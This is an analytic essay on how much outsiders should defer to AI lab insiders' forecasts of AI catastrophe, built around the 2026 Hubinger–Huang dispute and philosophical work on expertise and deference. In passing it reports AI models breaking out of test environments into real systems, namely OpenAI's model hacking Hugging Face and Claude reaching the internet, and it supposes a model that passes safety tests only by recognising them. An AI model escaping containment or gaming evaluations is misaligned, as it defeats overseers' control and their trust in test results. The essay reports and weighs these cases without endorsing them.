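# How much weight outsiders should give AI lab insiders on catastrophic risk

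## What lab insiders say about AI catastrophe, and what it means to defer to them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some people who work at them have said for years that the technology could end in catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others in the industry call this nonsense. Outsiders have to decide how much to believe each side without seeing the unreleased models or the internal test results. Patients have long had the same problem with surgeons, and car owners with mechanics, but in September 2026 a very large number of people faced it at the same time.

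In the second week of that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (getting an AI smarter than the sharpest human minds to do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* carried his words in full. A few days later, Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that labs run their models on, called the worries "made up".

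Huang and Hubinger disagree, though less squarely than it sounded. Huang's most exact figure, from a television interview quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end* (2026), is a 0% chance that the world ends in 2030. Hubinger's 10% is for a decade that runs to 2036, and it was his own number, not Anthropic's. He also called the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* noted. Somebody could, at a stretch, hold both views by putting all of the danger after 2030. But in July Huang had also dismissed the end of humanity as "complete nonsense" without giving a date, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) recalled.

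Of the two, only Hubinger is an insider, meaning a current or former researcher, other employee or executive of a frontier lab. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he described a report that his team wrote for Anthropic's board as part of the release of the Claude 3 models. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells to the labs and has invested in some of its own customers. He has a large financial stake in the industry, but he does not work at a lab and counts here as an outsider. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, is also an insider, though he left Google in 2023 and whatever he saw there is three years old.

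Hubinger was backing up Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, and the first public argument was largely about why anyone would say such a thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took the post for a communications gaffe or "fear marketing", with Anthropic weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of it might be publicity. According to Vesti.bg's *Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%*, she then said she would urge investors to stay away from a company with such values. *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) reported that Donald Trump rang Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference and told the audience that it was "all a hoax".

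The angriest response came from Newport, a computer scientist with no ties to the labs. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport accepted that the researchers believe what they say, and read their posts as an admission that a company is building what it thinks is a weapon of mass destruction.

The figure was not new. Researchers informally call a person's stated probability of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI their p(doom). Hinton had put his at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which is a vaguer event than everybody dying. Axios attributed the reaction to this post to a difference in how people understand such numbers. Lab insiders can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's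 head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Anyone who uses the number needs to know how it was meant, because a 10% that stands for "I have no idea, but it isn't negligible" is weaker evidence than a 10% that somebody worked out.

### Four kinds of statement

Hubinger's post was a forecast of catastrophe. Insiders also report what they have observed, give assurances about particular models, and call for policies. Outsiders have different grounds for believing each kind of statement, so they can reasonably accept one kind but not another from the same insider.

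Some of what lab insiders report is observation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in what should have been an isolated environment. The same month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from outside contractors' test environments and got into real computer systems. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic said that it had deliberately switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests and that somebody had misconfigured the environments. Because such incidents happen on a specific date and on machines whose owners have logs, a lab that invented one or played it down would run a real risk of exposure. Outsiders can still doubt whether a lab has disclosed every incident and whether it is right about the causes, so they can believe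 that Claude got into those systems without accepting that misconfiguration explains it.

A forecast of extinction has no such check. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock found that experts get away with vague predictions, and he proposed tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that this works less well when the prediction is the death of all humans. Forecasting smaller disasters partly solves the problem, because people would survive to check the result. Tetlock is part of a project that asks AI forecasters about losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI causes the largest of these losses by 2050 below 5%. Hubinger's figure is more than twice as high, even though it is for a worse event and covers less than half the time.

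The insider's access also improves a forecast less than it seems to. Hubinger has seen unreleased models, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and any inference from one to the other is theoretical. Some forecasts make part of that inference explicit. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI and a member of its board since September, expects permanent loss of control if somebody builds superintelligence without better alignment than exists now. A reader can judge separately how likely that condition is, whereas Hubinger's 10% combines all such conditions into a single number.

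Insiders' access counts for most when they give an assurance about a particular model, because the model exists and they have tested it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a safety report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' ability to automate AI research as low. According to Vesti.bg, the company also said that it was less confident of this than before and saw early signs of a possible acceleration. Hubinger said on AXRP that part of the job is stress-testing the company's own work, including whether the evaluations cover every threat they should and whether the safeguards are enough for the level of risk. An outsider who believes the assurance is therefore trusting the tests, the people who decided what to test for, and a company that is evaluating its own product. The assurance also goes out of date with the next model, which is why Hubinger could call present risk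 low and the coming decade dangerous without contradicting himself.

Of the things insiders say, calls for a policy depend most on questions where they have no special knowledge. CBS News reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei also called for a slower pace. Agreeing with the letter requires a forecast, but also judgments about what governments can do, how rivals abroad would respond, and how much benefit is worth giving up for how much safety. A researcher who trains models has no obvious advantage on the last three. The same applies to Huang's advice that the industry should go "as fast as we can".

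Newport makes these judgments separately. He rejects the forecast because he does not think that agents built on language models (programs that repeatedly prompt a model for the next step and then carry it out) can become superintelligent. He accepts the labs' observations, including OpenAI's reassuring finding of no high-severity incidents in a scan of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work. He also wants the labs to stop work on one type of agent, which has hacking tools and few restraints and runs for days without supervision. Huang makes a similar distinction. Raj quotes him as saying that whistleblowing is fine, but that predictions about the future are less so because they are "not grounded in science". The distinction is fair, but it also applies to his own estimate of 0%.

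### Deference, and how to put a number on it

To defer to someone is to move your belief towards theirs because they hold it, and not because of the reasons they give. If a mechanic says your brake pads are worn and you believe him without seeing them, you are deferring to him. Hubinger's post relied mostly on this kind of trust, since it did not spell out how AI might wipe people out, an omission GDN Online noted. Anyone who raised their own estimate of the risk after reading it was deferring to him.

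An outsider can defer to an insider to different degrees. She can ignore the speaker altogether, as Trump did. She can adopt the speaker's belief outright, raising her estimate from 1% to 10% because Hubinger's is 10%. Between these, she can treat his statement as one piece of evidence among others. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) takes roughly this middle position. It says it is reckless not to take seriously people who see unreleased models, but concedes that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Both claims can be true, but together they don't tell a reader how much to change her estimate.

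There is a standard piece of arithmetic for that. Write the belief as odds, so that a 20% chance becomes 1 to 4. Then

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are what you believed before hearing the statement, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the thing is true than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that you would have heard the same words either way, and so have learned nothing.

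We can put invented numbers on the garage example. One car in five of your car's age has worn brakes, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A careful garage recommends new brakes for 90% of the cars that need them and 10% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so its recommendation raises the odds to 9 to 4, or about a 69% chance that you need brakes. Now suppose the mechanic earns commission and recommends new brakes for 95% of the cars that need them and 60% of those that don't. The ratio falls to about 1.6 and the chance to 28%, not much above the 20% you started with. But this mechanic says the brakes are fine for only 5% of the cars with worn brakes and 40% of the others. If he says yours are fine, the ratio is one-eighth and the chance drops to 3%. His recommendation to buy brakes is very weak evidence, but his reassurance is strong evidence. How much a conflict of interest should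 make you doubt a statement therefore depends on whether the statement serves that interest.

The same calculation shows what full deference to Hubinger would take. Someone who moves from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 10% (1 to 9) has treated his post as having a likelihood ratio of 11. This assumes that a senior alignment researcher is eleven times as likely to post such a thing in a world where AI is going to kill everyone as in a world where it isn't. That seems a lot to assume about one post, since people who work on alignment tend to be worried, and some such people would probably exist in either world. The required ratio depends heavily on the starting probability, and someone who starts at 5% needs a ratio of only about 2.

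### Lying, bias and ignorance

Most of the September argument was about likelihood ratios, though hardly anyone described it that way. Critics had three different complaints about the people speaking and often did not say which one they meant.

One complaint about insiders who warn of catastrophe is that they are lying. Huang came close to saying this when he said of them that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", a remark Hong (2026) used as a headline. Huang had already told investors that talk of cybersecurity dangers was a way to create demand for products about to go on sale. Coxon's insistence that his warning was no marketing stunt and Hubinger's phrase "really do earnestly believe" address only this charge.

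With sincere bias, by contrast, the speaker believes what they say, but a conflict of interest has helped to shape the belief. A conflict of interest is a stake in money, career or standing that could bias someone's judgment, whether or not they notice. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine techno-optimist. Huang's financial stake is large. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on 14 September as investors worried about a slowdown in AI spending, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Hubinger also has a stake, because the importance of his career depends on the danger being real.

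A speaker can also be truthful and disinterested and still not know the risk. Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but said in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". If he is right, Hubinger's sincerity and salary are both irrelevant. That doesn't help Huang, though, because when nobody knows how to estimate a chance, "complete nonsense" is harder to defend than a rough 10%.

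Lying, bias and ignorance also call for different checks. An outsider who suspects lying can ask what the speaker gave up to make the statement, or look for documents that contradict it. Checking for bias means finding out which conclusion the speaker's stake favors, as with the mechanic on commission. Only a record of earlier judgments, or some sign that the speaker has seen something relevant, helps rule out ignorance, so even strong proof that Hubinger means what he says would not reduce the doubt about what he knows.

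There are three main positions on how far to defer to insiders. Some people think insiders' views deserve extra weight, others that insiders' forecasts deserve no more weight than anyone else's, and others that insiders' warnings deserve more trust than their reassurances. They disagree about what insiders can see that outsiders cannot, which way money and position sway insiders' views, what it proves when an insider resigns or gives up a fortune in shares, how much it matters that many insiders agree, and how accurate their past judgments have been.

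## The case for giving insiders extra weight

The case for moving a long way towards insiders' views starts from how little anyone can check alone. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

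Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it herself, if she has good reason to think that an expert has good evidence. Knowing that he has done the work may give her that reason. Her belief can be rational even if she could not do the work herself, judge its quality, or follow an explanation of it. Hardwig points to a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If relying on other people is irrational, then nobody rationally believes the result, including those who published it. Hardwig says that a person who insisted on thinking everything through for herself would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs".

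Suppose an outsider puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%. She has never trained a large model or tested one for deception, and her estimate probably comes from a general sense that the world doesn't end. Hubinger works on the problem for a living. For the argument to hold, he only has to be better than she is at forecasting extinction, even if he isn't good at it. Hardwig thinks even a lesser expert will do better than a layperson.

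This assumes that studying a question for a long time helps to answer it, as Hardwig acknowledges. People who give insiders' forecasts no special weight deny that this holds for extinction. Hardwig also allows that a layperson can refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such charges matter more when they come from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because a fellow expert can test a biased person's arguments, while a layperson can only accept or reject them. So the critics who questioned motives in September were not committing the ad hominem fallacy.

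Hardwig's other exception, disagreement among experts, is more awkward for the case for deference. He concedes that the layperson then has no method to settle the matter and must either suspend judgment or pick a side for reasons that aren't rational. People who know AI well do disagree about extinction, so deference is justified only if outsiders have some way to tell which experts to trust.

### Goldman's five tests

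Alvin Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that a layperson can have evidence about experts even when she has none about their subject, just as a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

Outsiders can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but they can watch a debate. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which people can learn. An alignment researcher ought to do well in such a debate, having heard the usual objections many times. But neither Hubinger's post nor Huang's "complete nonsense" gave much of an argument, so anyone who saw only those two statements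 learned very little about which man knew more.

Agreement among experts adds weight only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if they were wrong. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose a colleague would back Hubinger 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong. Her likelihood ratio is 1, so her support adds nothing. If she would back him 80% of the time when he is right but only 40% when he is wrong, her support doubles the odds that he is right. Her support could count in this way even if she knows him, for example because she looked for a flaw in his reasons and found none, or ran different experiments at a rival lab.

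Goldman treats credentials as mostly another form of agreement, since examiners pass the candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. A job at Anthropic shows that people who build models think the employee is good at building or testing them, and Hinton's Nobel Prize is similar evidence about his work on neural networks. Nobody awards a credential for predicting whether AI will kill everyone, so a researcher's credentials support a report of what a model did last month more than a forecast about 2036.

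As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published studies of new cancer drugs. In that comparison, 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that large gap could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because everyone an outsider might consult has it. Both kinds of bias could affect a lab researcher, who usually owns shares in a company that sells AI and may belong to a safety field that gets money because people are frightened.

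Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence that she can be trusted. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An expert who is repeatedly right earns the trust of people who can't follow her methods. Forecasters can't build such a record on extinction, but lab researchers also predict what next year's models will be able to do, and outsiders can check those predictions a year later. A good record on these would be some reason to give their views on catastrophic risk extra weight, although a person could be excellent at predicting what models can do without being good at predicting how they will affect the world.

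Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem altogether. Lab researchers do well on Goldman's test of credentials, could do well on arguments, and leave real doubts on the rest. But the outsider ought to apply the same tests to her own 1% estimate. She has no relevant credentials, no record of past forecasts, and no arguments that anyone has tried to refute. Her advantage is that she has no stake in the answer. This comparison is the strongest support that Goldman's tests give to deference.

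### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Say the outsider decides that Hubinger passes. Philosophers disagree about what she should then do with his 10%.

Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), adapts an idea Joseph Raz developed for political authority. On this view, called pre-emption, an authority's belief replaces the outsider's own reasons. The outsider still has those reasons but stops weighing them, as a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being late. Jennifer Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) takes the total-evidence view, on which experts are advisers. Lackey compares them to expert witnesses in court, whose testimony the jury weighs with everything else it has heard.

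The two views lead to very different estimates. Under pre-emption, the outsider who starts at 1% moves to 10% when she hears Hubinger's estimate of 10%, and so do her neighbor who started at 0.01% and her brother who started at 50%. If he had said 40%, all three would have had the same reason to move to 40%. On the total-evidence view, each of them starts from their own odds. If they all give his statement a likelihood ratio of 3, she goes from 1% to about 2.9%, her neighbor from 0.01% to 0.03%, and her brother from 50% to 75%.

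The brother became more worried after hearing from Hubinger, who was less worried than he was. That makes sense only if Hubinger's figure reflects evidence that the brother didn't already have.

Raz argues for pre-emption on the basis of error rates. If an expert is right more often than you are, then whenever you overrule him you return to your own higher error rate. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which subjects guess the next color of a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

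Lackey has two good replies. A person could match the rats without setting aside any of her own reasons, by giving the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh them. She could also do better than the rats by following the expert except when he is plainly wrong. Zagzebski says that a patient may stop treating a doctor as an authority if he prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But as Lackey points out, the patient can only see that the prescription is mad by weighing it against other things she knows. Pre-emption also doesn't help an outsider who hears 10% from one insider and 0.1% from another.

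So Lackey has the stronger argument, but simply adding an expert's view to your own can go wrong too. Perhaps the outsider's 1% rests on the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Hubinger knows that, and presumably allowed for it before he arrived at 10%. If she starts from 1% and moves up only a little in response to his estimate, she has counted the same fact twice. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to ours nor always replace ours with them.

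### Trusting the information more than the judgment

Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, has a more exact way of handling this. To treat someone as an expert is to let your probability follow theirs, whatever it turns out to be:

P(H | the adviser has probability function P′) = P′(H)

Here H is the claim, such as rain tomorrow, and P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities. If she says 60%, you believe 60%. Elga points out that you are then trusting two separate things. One is her information, since you assume she knows everything you know and more. The other is her judgment, meaning how she gets from that information to an opinion.

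Sometimes you know something that she doesn't. In Elga's example you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of it, gives rain a 5% chance. You should neither adopt her 5% nor ignore it. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding:

P(H | the adviser has probability function P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is your extra information.

An outsider can avoid double counting by starting from an insider's estimate and adjusting it only for evidence the insider lacks. Suppose the outsider is a public health official who knows something Hubinger doesn't about how hard it is to infect an entire population. Suppose also that what she knows is half as likely to be true in a world where AI kills everyone as in one where it doesn't. She starts from his odds of 1 to 9 and halves them to 1 to 18, or about 5%. She makes no adjustment for humanity having survived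 every technology so far, because he already knows that.

Bias is a fault of judgment. Elga's example of such a fault is a forecaster who has plenty of data but is obviously drunk. He says people should defer to her judgment only partially, but not ignore her. An outsider can treat a lab researcher the same way if she trusts his information but suspects that his career has pushed his estimate up. If she knew that events such researchers gave a 10% chance had happened 4% of the time, she could read his 10% as 4%. Nobody has such a record for extinction, so the size of the correction is a guess. Elga doesn't offer a way to estimate it. He says that how far to trust a given adviser is a huge and difficult question that depends on the subject.

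He also thinks that complete deference is hardly ever reasonable. If his forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Some people find extinction by AI similarly absurd, so they treat Hubinger's 10% mainly as evidence about his judgment.

### Deferring at a discount

Lab staff who make the case in public often begin by insisting that their worry is sincere. One employee of a frontier lab, answering a skeptic in an online discussion, wrote that fears of extinction "aren't coming from a place of hype" and that people who know more about the technology "generally get more worried rather than less". The employee granted that executives might be faking their concern, but thought that if so, they were doing it to placate worried staff rather than to impress investors. The employee also said that ordinary staff talk about extinction more than executives do, and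 that executives tend to go quiet as commercial pressure grows.

The remark about knowledge matters more for deference than the defense of anyone's sincerity. Elga's rules also cover a person's own future opinions. If the outsider expects that a year inside a lab would raise her estimate of the risk from 1% to 8%, she has reason to move towards 8% now. That doesn't hold if she expects the year to damage her judgment, as an evening of drinking would. Skeptics think it might, because she would be surrounded by worried people whose approval she wanted. Knowledge and worry may also go together because worried people are more likely to take the trouble to learn.

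A participant in another discussion, who worked outside the labs, described a compromise called deferring "at a discount". This person finds the arguments of people who know a lot about AI fairly persuasive and reaches a "middling high" probability, then lowers it to about 5% to account for social pressures in the circles where those people live and work. That is about half of Hubinger's 10%. Discounting in this way is sensible but very hard to do well. The same participant noticed that it gives insiders a reason to name more extreme numbers, since they can expect listeners to mark them down. Someone else asked why the answer was 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000, and suspected that 5% was just a way of saying "can't rule it out". There is no good answer to that objection without a reason for the size of the discount.

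However much outsiders discount insiders' estimates, they can still treat insiders' concern as a reason to study the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes reaching a similar conclusion in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. Jacob Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, when he announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers had always worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI, and that he had thought much less about it than about the climate. He joined the panel and started reading, without adopting those people's probabilities.

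Arguments about extinction come in layers, with standard objections, standard replies, and replies to those. Gowers says he was a bit embarrassed to find that nearly all of his own came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, in which his main point was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. The recording never came out, and Gowers suspects he offered Yudkowsky little of interest. He says he is still far too uncertain to press any particular view of the risk on his readers.

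Tsimerman is a mathematician and not a lab insider, so Gowers's reason for looking into the question did not depend on private access. The same reason applies to Hubinger's post, even for someone who gives the post a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, because a few evenings of reading is a small effort compared with what is at stake.

Hardwig would be uneasy about this, because he says a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and diagnose himself. But most of the argument that AI could cause extinction is in print, and Gowers read Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on it within a day. He can't learn from the book how the newest unreleased models behave in tests, so he has to rely on the people who ran the tests for that.

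## The case for giving insiders' forecasts no special weight

An outsider can trust lab staff about what happened in their tests without trusting their forecasts for 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument for distrusting such forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is well enough supported to guide a government. When they reissued the essay in autumn 2026, they said the newer estimates were no more rigorous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly cautions that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds.

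If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask how they got the number. A forecaster can answer by pointing to past cases, working from a theory, or asking others to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three answers fail for AI.

Car insurers estimate risk by counting past crashes among similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but that choice might move the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is most of what forecasters are unsure about. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting the deaths AI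 has already caused wouldn't help, because there are too few to show a trend, and the trend would describe today's technology rather than the future technology people fear.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare the big ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing a human-level system would need, based on guesses about how much computing a brain does. Even if those guesses are right, the estimates don't cover whether people would keep control of the system.

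Insiders' forecasts therefore rest on judgment, and people's judgments differ. At the end of a months-long tournament in 2022, the forecasts of some AI experts and some forecasting specialists were still a hundredfold apart.

### Could a good record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster who can't explain her judgment can't rely on her record either when the risks are very small. F and G each forecast a huge number of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but it would take a very long time to find that out from their records.

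The usual way to compare forecasters is a scoring rule, a formula that rewards them for putting high probabilities on things that happen. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. G does worse than F only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. Under the logarithmic rule, G's average loss on each of those events is roughly ε, so the gap over all events is roughly ε², or 1 in 10,000. Luck moves the scores far more than that. Their variance is about 0.1, so the random error in an average over N events is about √(0.1/N), and for that to be much smaller than ε² we need

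N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts

Under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, N is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

That conclusion is too strong. N is so large because the score mixes the tiny risks with everything else. Someone could instead look only at the 1% forecasts and count how many came true. If the risks really were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of 300 such forecasts came true, but if they were one in a million, almost certainly none would. Gross exaggeration would therefore show up within a few hundred forecasts of rare events, if an insider ever made that many.

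Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason to doubt that a forecasting record would settle the matter. Being very good at predicting elections would not make someone's forecasts about aliens convincing, because the two subjects have so little in common. They think the same is true of extinction and anything else a lab researcher could have forecast so far. They do think that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, and that skill at forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, who agrees with them about milestones, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that putting numbers on beliefs is worthwhile partly because it lets others track who turns out to be right.

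### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify restrictive policies, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using the results. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that imposes a burdensome policy therefore owes the public an explanation, especially when some people bear much more of the burden than others. In their example, a government restricts the open release of AI models. A small company that depends on open models can fairly ask why it should give them up, and it can't examine the reasons behind an answer like "a senior researcher at Anthropic thinks the risk is over 10%."

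This premise also explains why the essay discusses at length how estimates might be too high but hardly mentions how they might be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and at present those people cite high estimates. If someone used a low estimate to justify a restriction, Narayanan and Kapoor would want it to receive the same scrutiny.

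The premise is reasonable, but it only covers what a government may do with an estimate, not what a citizen should believe. It also doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader objected in a comment on the essay, if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that a policy would raise it.

They also make a claim about belief, that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about extinction "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". To support it, they need a reason to think that working at a lab doesn't improve a person's hunches, and psychologists have supplied one.

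### When to trust an expert's instincts

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitions failed and Klein for studying firefighters whose intuitions were right, but they mostly agreed. For example, nurses who had seen many sick babies in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out those with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how.

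Long-term political forecasting is at the other extreme. Tetlock found that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the specialists. They point out that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody could have known how.

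Building AI models meets both conditions fairly well. A researcher who changes how a model learns can often see the effect on its test scores within days, and she can repeat this hundreds of times. So if she has a bad feeling about a training run, her colleagues should probably investigate.

Predicting a catastrophe meets neither condition. No AI has ever wiped out a species, so nobody has been able to learn the warning signs. The outcome also depends on elections, wars and the behavior of rival companies, the kinds of events Tetlock's specialists could not foresee. Forecasters will also get little useful feedback. Hubinger and Huang both thought humanity would most likely still exist in 2036, so its survival until then will barely help show which of them was right, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to learn from the result.

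Research on making models safe probably falls in between, because its feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had a knack for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Similarly, if a model behaved well only because it had learned to recognize tests, a safety researcher could grow wrongly confident as it passed more of them. This is a reason to be especially wary of insiders' reassurances.

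Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are experts in some parts of their job and not in others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable can be poor at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals have trouble telling where their own skill ends, and their confidence is a bad guide. Klein found that engineers and weather forecasters usually resist giving opinions outside their field. If lab researchers were like that, Hubinger's willingness to name a figure would count slightly in its favor. But the people Klein had in mind work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, and someone forecasting extinction has none of these.

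The theory is about intuitive judgments, though, which come to mind without visible reasoning. It counts against a 10% estimate posted on X without an argument, and equally against Huang's "complete nonsense". It has little bearing on a forecast argued step by step, since an outsider can examine the steps herself.

### Knowing about models, and knowing about plagues and wars

One of those steps has to explain how everybody dies, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the labs, thinks insiders are badly placed to explain that. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in all, against people who had called him a Democratic operative or an entry-level employee. Marcus accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at those labs think, but regards part of what he said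 as outside his expertise. Marcus sees little reason to believe that lab staff understand how the world works beyond their technical field, and says that those who expect doom seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works".

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quoted specialists with similar complaints. Herbert Lin, who studies nuclear security at Stanford, said there are "precious few AI people who actually know anything" about nuclear weapons. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that making a pathogen depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that one mistake can ruin it. He also pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute,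 noted that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. The attackers who used the Stuxnet worm against Iran's facilities had to get it in on a USB drive. Khlaaf was once a safety engineer at OpenAI, so anyone who defers to insiders just because they are insiders has to defer to her too.

The scope argument is easiest to judge if we split Hubinger's 10% into steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within the decade, a 25% chance that it then acts against people, and an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it does, which multiply to 10%. His work is relevant to the first two estimates, so an outsider might accept those and ask a biologist about the third. If the biologist says 10% instead of 80%, the total drops to 1.25%. On this reading, the scope argument supports deferring to Hubinger on part of the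 forecast rather than ignoring him.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, told Scripps News that the exact route doesn't matter. He worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and come up with weapons more advanced than ours. If he is right, Xing, the biologist, isn't an expert on the 80% either, because Xing knows how hard it is for human beings to make a virus, and Soares is talking about an AI that would be much better at biology. Xing calls this kind of appeal "handwaving" and says it isn't good enough for legislation. Soares's reply is coherent, but it implies that nobody has expertise on that part of the forecast, so it gives no reason to prefer Hubinger's figure to Xing's.

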